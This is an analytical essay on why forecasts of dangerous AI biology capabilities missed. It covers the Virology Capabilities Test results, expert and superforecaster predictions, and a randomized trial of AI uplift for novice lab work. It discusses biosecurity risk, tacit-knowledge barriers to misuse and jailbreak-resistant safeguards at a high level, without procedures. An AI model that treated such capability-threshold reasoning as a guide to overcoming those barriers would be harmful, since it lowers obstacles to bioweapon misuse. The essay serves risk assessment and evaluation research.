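# How human ideas of difficulty distort forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

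## Why human difficulty misleads forecasts of dangerous AI

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will be able to do the things that worry safety researchers most, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. AI developers and governments plan around these dates. Most of these are things some people can already do, so forecasters naturally start from how hard they are for a person. Human-difficulty intuition is the assumption that tasks that are hard or prestigious for people will be hard for machines, and that tasks that are ordinary for people will be easy for machines. Two results from biology give some reason to distrust it.

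In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) estimated when a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most of them put the date after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team by April 2025. The institute later asked another panel to predict the results of a trial in which novices, people with little or no training in the field, attempted three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would finish all three.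 In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the novices who had only the internet, a difference well within what chance would produce.

So forecasters were at least five years late in predicting what AI could do, and their estimate of how many beginners would succeed with its help was about five times too high. Part of the explanation is that the two forecasts concerned different kinds of measurement. The virology test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The laboratory trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. A model can score well on a benchmark and give little uplift, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. But each panel knew which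 kind of result it was forecasting, and one still guessed too low while the other guessed too high. An old observation from robotics offers one possible explanation.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move about. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage. Moravec's explanation is that animals have competed for food, space and mates for about a billion years, and the winners were often those that could most quickly produce a correct action from poor information. Humans inherited large sensory and motor regions in the brain that do this very well and mostly without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps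 less than 100,000 years old, and people have not yet mastered it. On Moravec's account, they wrongly assume that the tasks they find hard are hard in themselves.

Erdil (2024) gives two examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads. But software took until the 2010s to match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, a task anyone can do. Newer systems show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People are right 90.1% of the time, according to United Nations University.

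Moravec also recalled that in the early 1970s, some of the people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robotics was going badly because less intellectually able people went into it. He called this snobbery. Robotics got poor results because its problem, though unglamorous, was harder than the reasoning researchers' problems.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among four fallacies behind overconfident AI predictions. She traces it from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. Simon held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, the time it takes you to recognise your mother. Ng also used human thinking time as a guide, suggesting in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental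 task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

### How a hard skill becomes a late date

Moravec was writing about what machines could do. To explain a bad forecast, we also need to know how forecasters get from a skill's difficulty to a date. Analysts of catastrophic risk often begin with a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm and every step they would have to complete. Suppose one step is working out why a virus culture keeps failing, and no AI system can do it yet, so there is no record of success to extrapolate from. The forecaster instead pictures a human who can do it, a senior virologist with decades of experience. Because so few people ever acquire the skill, it seems to the forecaster that it must be far beyond today's chatbots, and therefore many years away.

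Erdil argues that people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the median person, or by how they themselves compare with the best. Skills that evolution has refined under heavy selection pressure vary little between people, so they look easy. By this measure, chess seems harder than language, and language seems harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the exact reverse.

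The rarity of a skill among people is a poor guide to how long AI will take to acquire it. Virologists are scarce partly because the subject is difficult, but also because training takes years, laboratories have few places, and most people would rather do something else. Software is not scarce in this way, because a developer can train it once and copy it at will. A forecaster who counts virologists is therefore partly measuring what it takes to educate people.

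A wrong forecast of when AI will reach a dangerous capability matters because risk estimates and safety plans depend on it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team on the troubleshooting test. Most of those experts thought AI was years away from matching the team, so the lower estimate presumably assumed a late date. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A developer who expects to reach one in 2031 has little reason to finish those safeguards in 2026.

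The same route produces forecasts that are too early when the skill is ordinary. Driving is about as ordinary as skilled behaviour gets, and Mitchell collects the predictions: a *Guardian* headline from 2015 promised readers that from 2020 they would be permanent back-seat drivers, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None of it had happened when she wrote in 2021. (Musk also had cars to sell, which is a reminder that intuition about difficulty is rarely the only thing going on.)

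Forecasts can also assume ordinary skills without anyone noticing. A virologist who can diagnose a failed culture can also handle a pipette, read a smudged label and remember to return on the right day. A threat model written with that person in mind may not list these things as steps, since every human candidate can do them. For a machine, or a novice taking instructions from one, any of them may be the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole because it is the least likely to succeed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) described this error in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*. As he explains elsewhere, people hear that an AI system has performed some task and infer that it is competent in the whole area, an inference that usually works with humans.

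Some forecasters now judge a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person instead of by how rare the skill is. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. This measure is useful because forecasters can take it repeatedly and plot a trend. But it is still based on human performance, and two tasks that each take an expert four hours may not be equally hard for a machine.

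This account of how forecasters reason is a reconstruction. A survey answer of "after 2030" is consistent with their judging a skill's rarity from its prestige and then converting that rarity into years, but they could have reached the same answer in several other ways.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes Moravec's paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026. He argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Testing it would mean sampling tasks, rating each for human and machine difficulty, and plotting the two ratings. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe and measuring the brightness of an image, are easy for both people and machines, and programmers solve thousands of them without attracting attention. Others,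 such as predicting stock prices and picking hit songs, are hard for both, so serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Researchers care about the remaining tasks, which are either easy for people and hard for machines, like playing soccer, or the reverse, like searching the web. Looking only at these tasks guarantees a strong negative correlation between human and machine difficulty.

An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes much the same argument but points to memory instead of research incentives, because people remember the surprising cases. It concludes that human and machine difficulty are only loosely aligned, rather than opposites.

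Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but it may depend on everything animal brains could already do, in which case there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn easily. The programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules. A forecast based on the paradox would also have missed the progress in computer vision. Vision was once a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, but machines improved dramatically at it around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared.

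Moravec's paradox has been tested, if exam questions count. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave over 20 models questions whose difficulty for real students was already on record. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Questions that were easy for students but that most models got wrong made up at most 1.3% of any set. These results count against the popular version of the paradox, which predicts a negative correlation, and almost as much against the intuition that what is hard for humans is hard for machines, which predicts a strong positive one. The low medical correlation deserves some caution because three quarters of the medical questions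 were solved by nearly all the models, leaving little variation in difficulty to rank.

Other narrow comparisons give mixed results. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) found that model accuracy on text reasoning falls steadily as the questions get harder for people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of machine grading, found that the short answers human graders disagreed about were not reliably the ones models graded badly. To reconcile such findings, a commenter on the forum post suggested that difficulty runs along many scales, and that humans and machines may agree closely within one scale but sit at very different points on another. If so, human difficulty could help predict which logic puzzle a model will fail, but not whether models will master virology before folding laundry. Threat forecasts mostly depend on comparisons between such different kinds of task, which exam questions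 cannot provide.

Narayanan's objection seriously weakens the slogan that hard things are easy for AI, but human ideas of difficulty can mislead forecasters even if the slogan is false. This happens if difficulty for humans correlates poorly with difficulty for AI and forecasters assume it correlates well. Narayanan also blames belief in Moravec's paradox for alarm about imminent superhuman reasoning and for false comfort about robots. Those errors are the opposite of the ones above, because a forecaster who believes the paradox will expect prestigious skills too soon and ordinary ones too late. The same panel of experts could make both kinds of error.

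His own advice is to stop relying on prediction, because new technology spreads slowly and leaves time to adapt. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. This argument is more persuasive for jobs than for weapons, because a single attacker does not have to wait for an industry to retool. Still, the laboratory trial partly supports him, because most of the novices could not finish the work even though the models contained the knowledge it required.

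### What would count as evidence

A fair test of the prestige explanation starts with a dated forecast on a question precise enough to settle, and an outcome measured on the same terms. Many AI predictions don't meet these requirements. Ruling out other reasons for a forecast's error is harder.

Forecasters may expect all AI capabilities too late, whether or not the tasks are prestigious. Or the capability may have arrived in a jump that no method would have predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Forecasters may also have misjudged the people rather than the AI. In the laboratory trial, the median forecast for novices with only the internet was 12%, nearly double the true figure,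 and no theory about AI can explain an error in the forecast for a group that had no AI.

The cleanest test would be to ask one panel, on the same day, when AI will acquire each of many skills, and later check whether the forecasts were too late by a wider margin for skills that people regard more highly. That requires a measure of how highly people regard each skill, or at least of how rare it is. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) attempts something close to such a measure for the labour market. It uses AI models to score some 19,000 job tasks on how much human performance varies, how much tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down) they involve, how much data is available and how efficiently the brain handles them. Management and science rank as most exposed to automation, and construction and maintenance as least. But the index assumes Moravec's paradox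 and gives no dates, so it cannot show whether anyone's forecast was biased.

The two biology results have dates and outcomes, which makes them better evidence than most of the literature. But they come from different panels, and one tests a model answering questions while the other tests beginners working at a lab bench. The mistaken virology forecast would be much stronger evidence for the prestige explanation if the same experts had predicted the right date, or one that was too early, for AI to acquire a skill that nobody admires.

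## Virology troubleshooting: a test passed years before experts expected

The test that AI passed years earlier than experts forecast was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. The candidate reads about an experiment, often with an image of the result, and has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Laboratories routinely use the methods for legitimate research, though many could also help someone misuse a virus. The developers left out a small amount of material that they judged too hazardous.

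According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience submitted over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The developers then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

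In the format SecureBio prefers, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the candidate gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone choosing at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries, and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. Even a knowledgeable person will score low under this rule. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will get a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power is about 0.21).

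Real experts did about that well. They averaged 22.1% with internet access, on questions SecureBio matched to their stated areas of expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, reports that there were 36 experts and that the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because the experts answered only parts of it, comparing scores on the same questions is fairer, and on those o3 beat 94% of the experts. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten 75%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, about a year before SecureBio reported the result.

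### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who should have been well placed to answer its questions. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters had qualified through geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

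One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is harder than beating the average virologist, because team members can pool their knowledge and only the best team counts. The median respondent expected AI to do it only after 2030. (The institute writes of matching that team in its summary and outperforming it in a chart, but the difference hardly matters when the forecast was off by more than five years.)

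When the forecasts were made, nobody knew how well such a team would do. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the comparison with human teams only after seeing the forecasts. The comparison showed that o3 had reached the bar by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second bar, for long-form answers to questions about creating biological threats.

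### What the risk estimates mean

The experts estimated a 0.3% risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by the first quarter of 2026. The superforecasters gave similar figures. Such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years at the lower rate and once every 67 years at the higher.

A model's troubleshooting score matters for epidemic risk because the expertise it measures is scarce. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, explains that high barriers to entry have kept the number of people with these skills small, which has limited the chance of misuse. OpenAI similarly hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. If that is right, a model that supplies the missing advice removes a real obstacle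 to misuse.

But the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is not an estimate of how much danger o3 added. Experts who expected AI to match the team after 2030 would take a match by early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought. Some of the extra risk presumably comes from what else AI could do by 2028 at that pace. The experts were also guessing about an event so rare that they had little past data to go on.

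Another estimate from the study makes the 1.5% look even less reliable. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. One would expect this estimate to be the higher of the two, since non-experts producing live virus is surely a more direct danger than a model answering questions about failed experiments. The difference may be noise, since the panel was small, or the experts may have taken success on the test as a sign of much broader ability.

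The forecasters thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline, if leading models were proprietary and resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. In 2026, some strong models are not proprietary. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions of a revised VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

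A high score doesn't guarantee that a beginner can use the model well, either. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a science education and gave them five hours to plan, on paper, the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used an early version of the company's Beam model and half used Kimi K3. Both models score more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only virology questions, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The trial was tiny and had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure uplift, but it does suggest that these people lacked more than troubleshooting advice. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio had already shifted its emphasis during 2025 from tests of what a model knows about biology towards tests of whether it expands people's ability to cause harm.

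### Why AI could do this early

SecureBio had expected individual virologists to do better. It explains that the correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how reliably a candidate reaches the consensus of specialists. Someone who has spent ten years on one group of viruses, using a handful of techniques, will not know what everyone else has learned, and normally doesn't need to, because they can ask. SecureBio's writer recalls taking pictures of cells and gels during a PhD to colleagues who had worked with some variant of the technique for two to twenty years.

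A language model has read across all of these specialties. Papers, patents and online forums contain fragments of what the colleagues would have said, and training combines them. Knowledge can therefore be tacit for every individual expert and still be present in the written record as a whole. The developers' web-search filter removed questions that a non-expert could look up, but it could not remove knowledge that exists only in pieces across many documents. (A test made of written statements also leaves out the kind of tacit knowledge that lies in the hands, which nobody can tick as true or false.)

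The timing fits this account, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the typical expert without the long step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI and others began training into models in autumn 2024. Training on a wide range of text therefore seems to have been enough for them to outscore the median virologist, although later models have extended the lead.

Scores on SecureBio's other knowledge tests are a rough check on the idea. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and World-Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The table gives results for two of OpenAI's 2026 models, with the tests ordered by human experts' scores. The figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and from OpenAI and Reflection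 AI.

| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | median below 33% | about 60% | not reported |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | median below 31% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | mean 22.1% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| World-Class Biology | mean below 14% | about 68% | 61.6% |

Astra's scores leave out questions it refused to answer. Human scores fall by more than half between the first test and the last, while GPT-5.6 Sol does best on the last. Across these four tests, people do worse when fewer people have the knowledge being tested, but the model's scores are almost unrelated to how rare that knowledge is. This is a problem for forecasters who use rarity to judge how far away a capability is. However, there are only four tests, and the experts often answered only a subset of the questions.

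Two of OpenAI's own tests fit less well with the idea that models succeed because of scattered text. If that were true, models should beat experts more easily on published procedures than on unpublished ones, but the opposite happened. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, written by scientists with PhDs, about errors in laboratory procedures that are not available online. Astra scored 48.4%, well above the 36.4% that marks the 80th percentile of experts. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about glaring errors in commonly published procedures. Astra scored 41.4%, below the experts' 80th percentile of 54%. Counting refusals as correct answers doesn't change either result.

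Most of this reversal comes from the experts' scores, which differ by almost 18 points between the two tests. Astra's differ by 7 points in the opposite direction. Different experts took each test, so the comparison is rough, but whether a model is "better than experts" depends a good deal on which experts and which questions are used. Astra's result on unpublished procedures also suggests that it has learned something more general than the contents of particular documents.

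### Other explanations for the missed forecast

All-or-nothing scoring enlarges the models' existing lead over the experts. In the seven-statement example, a candidate who judges each statement correctly 89% of the time will get 44% of the questions right, which is about o3's score, while the expert who is right 80% of the time will get 21%. A 9-point lead on single statements becomes a 23-point lead on the test. Skill at multiple choice can't explain the results either, because models also beat the experts on World-Class Biology and TroubleshootingBench, where candidates write their own answers.

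Virologists who were busy or bored might also have performed below their ability. However, the models' lead does not depend on a few careless experts lowering the average. SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and outperformed every expert who had taken it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Low effort by the whole group would be harder to detect, and these scores cannot rule it out.

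Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, and wondered how to measure progress once experts' answers are no longer reliable. If the models were right, the test understates their ability. Faulty keys would also lower the highest score a perfect virologist could reach, which may be one reason the best result has risen only from 43.8% to about 58% in the 17 months between o3 and Astra.

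A stronger alternative to the prestige explanation is that the forecasters didn't know what AI could already do. They made their forecasts in the months before o3's result, apparently before SecureBio had published any scores. A forecaster who knew that a model released in February 2024 had already outscored the median expert would probably not have predicted that AI would take until after 2030 to match the top team. If so, the panel mainly misjudged AI's abilities at the time, and its view of how fast AI improves may have been reasonable.

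Virologists don't seem to have been following AI progress closely. SecureBio asked some VCT participants whether a model that good would help them in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains in productivity. Yet none of them said they currently used language models in their work. This was a different group from the forecasting panel, but many of the panel's experts came from the same professional community.

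Not knowing the scores only partly excuses the forecasters' error, because related evidence was available. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. On most of them, models were below the human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by 2025. Forecasters without a current score also still had to base their forecasts on something. If they pictured a senior virologist, then missing information and intuitions about human difficulty both contributed to the error, and the survey can't separate their effects.

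The panel may also have overestimated the virologists. A forecaster who expected the best of five expert teams to get 80% of the questions right would reasonably have chosen a late date, even with an accurate view of AI. SecureBio, which developed the test, was itself surprised by how low the human scores were. This is probably the most convincing alternative, but it is close to the prestige explanation, because overrating what experts know is one way of being misled by their standing. The experts' vanity need not be the cause, since the superforecasters' dates were also too late and they had no reputation in virology to protect.

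The panel's other forecasts may eventually help to decide between these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirteen AI capabilities, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. These apparently included helping non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, which requires lab work as well as good answers. If that capability arrives when the experts expected, their forecast will have been about right for a task that involves lab work and years too late for one that only involves answering questions. If it also arrives early, they probably underestimated the pace of AI progress in general.

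## Laboratory work by novices: less help from AI than experts expected

The closest public test of whether AI can help beginners with this kind of lab work is a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates and half were studying a biological science, so they were not typical members of the public.

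The study randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-2025. Their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the classifiers can't explain the result.

Both groups attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. For each task they received a goal and very little else. They had to work out which procedure to follow, pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which models the construction of a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (DNA assembly) and producing a harmless virus (virus production). The other two were a measurement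 exercise and a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

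AI looks more helpful in the results for individual tasks. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

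AI users also got further through the tasks they failed. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps of a task follow one another and a group that starts ahead will often stay ahead. In a separate model of how far each person progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So AI probably gave these novices some help, but not enough for noticeably more of them to finish within eight weeks.

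### What forecasters expected

Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core sequence. The ratio is the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
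| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters most accurately predicted how many novices would succeed, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the virologists gave the best forecast of the ratio, which measures what AI adds. Their 1.33 was the nearest to both the observed 0.79 and the pooled estimate of 1.42.

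The virologists overestimated how well novices would do with AI mainly because they misjudged beginners, while the superforecasters mainly misjudged how much AI would help. The virologists' forecast for the AI group was 7.7 times too high. Their forecast for unaided novices was 4.6 times too high, and they overestimated the ratio of AI-aided to unaided results by a further factor of 1.7. The superforecasters' forecast for unaided novices was only 1.2 times too high, but their ratio was 2.5 times the observed one.

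I am cautious about how good the virologists' ratio looks, because it is a ratio of medians, which can differ a lot from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind.

The ratio of a group's median forecasts can hide how much its members expected AI to help. Suppose three virologists forecast a rise from 10% to 40%, a rise from 30% to 90%, and no change from 40%. Their medians are 30% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 1.33, but two of the three expected AI to at least triple the success rate. There were also only 17 virologists, and which group was more accurate depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In percentage points, the superforecasters expected AI to add 8 and the virologists 10, so the superforecasters were slightly closer to the result of the trial, which found no gain.

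The trial is also stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast ratios. The panel's ratio of 2.25 lies inside both of the intervals above, so AI could have the effect the median forecaster expected. In the AI group, four of 77 people succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. All three forecasts for that group are higher. Among unaided novices, five of 76 succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The panel's forecast of 12% is within that range, and only the virologists' 30% is clearly too high.

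### Had the experts forgotten what it is like to be a beginner?

The virologists' 30% suggests that they had. People who have handled cells for years no longer notice most of what they do and may not count it as difficult. This mistake would resemble human-difficulty intuition, but it would be about people rather than AI.

Other explanations are also possible. Virologists usually see beginners who have a supervisor, a written procedure and colleagues nearby, and they may have pictured novices like that instead of people left alone with a list of materials. They also had little evidence to correct them. The trial's co-author Luca Righetti writes in a 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that experts had disagreed sharply about what novices could do unaided. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science generally,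 where laboratory skill isn't involved.

The trial's designers made a similar mistake, even though they had run pilot tests. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

| Task | Assumed, without and with AI | Observed, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% |
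| DNA assembly | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% |
| Virus production | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% |

The designers' planning assumption for unaided novices at cell culture, 53%, was almost exactly right, and their large errors were in the other two tasks. If they had simply forgotten how hard it is to work with one's hands, they should have misjudged cell culture too, because it depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues write that novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% assumption.

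The designers also expected AI to help most with DNA assembly and least with cell culture, but the opposite happened. Their expectation was reasonable, because DNA assembly involves more computer work, where a language model seems likely to help, and anyone who believed Moravec's paradox would have predicted the same. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and planning assumptions are not quite forecasts, since researchers have to assume an effect large enough for their trial to detect. The result still needs explaining, and a later analysis of the participants' records explains part of it.

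### Wrong advice at the computer

Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. This step requires only information, so a person with no practical skill could get it right. Hong and colleagues found that 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed during the lab work.

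*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reports a different count. Many of the 56 had requested the correct pieces of DNA along with others, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 33 had chosen the right pieces, 29 had also used the right method, and the same 12 succeeded.

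By this count, fewer of the failures happened in the laboratory. Of the 65 people in the AI group who did not complete DNA assembly, 17 never requested materials and 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Only the remaining 17 chose the right pieces and method and then failed in the laboratory. This raises the success rate for laboratory work from 12 out of 56 (21%) on the original count to 12 out of 29 (41%).

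The participants' conversations with the models help explain the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and did badly on poorly written questions. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have noticed the errors, but a novice has little to check the answers against. This may be why AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to get them right.

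Better advice would probably have produced some uplift. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed DNA assembly, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is generous, because those who chose correctly were probably more capable or more careful than the rest, but it is still far below the 85.5% the designers had assumed. More than half of the people with the right materials and method still failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

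The reanalysis therefore weakens the simplest explanation of the trial's result, that AI supplied the knowledge but novices lacked the manual skill to use it. Forecasters were also partly wrong about the AI itself. In mid-2025, models that outscored virologists on a troubleshooting test often gave novices bad advice on a step that is routine for a molecular biologist. Someone who inferred general competence from the test score would have made the mistake Brooks describes and missed this weakness.

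### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects the public from amateur bioweapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, is a standard source for the view that such know-how is a major obstacle. In the Hindustan Times article, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale warns that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, also concludes that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill are still significant barriers for non-experts, but it describes the evidence on AI's help in the laboratory as mixed.

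SecureBio's scientists think the term "tacit knowledge" covers too much. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) starts from an existing division into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of what is needed.

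To judge risk, Jia and colleagues prefer to rank skills by how long people take to learn them. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a procedure in the right order and recognising common problems each take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that the skills that take longest to learn are real barriers, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones, which hundreds of thousands of people have. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

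Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them presumably had teachers. The trial is better evidence about people working alone, and it supports part of the argument. Without AI or instruction, 78% of the internet group passed the warm-up in handling small volumes and 55% managed cell culture within eight weeks. But only 12% managed virus production, even though Active Site says the virus used is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. SecureBio's estimates of learning times draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the virologists who forecast 30% were experienced too.

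How reassuring the trial is depends on the comparison. A 6.6% success rate is low for a class of students, but it means about one beginner in fifteen completed the core sequence using only the internet. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, all of which a real attempt would require. Failure at any of these would stop an attempt, and their difficulty depends partly on money and access, so the strength of the barrier can't be judged from learning times.

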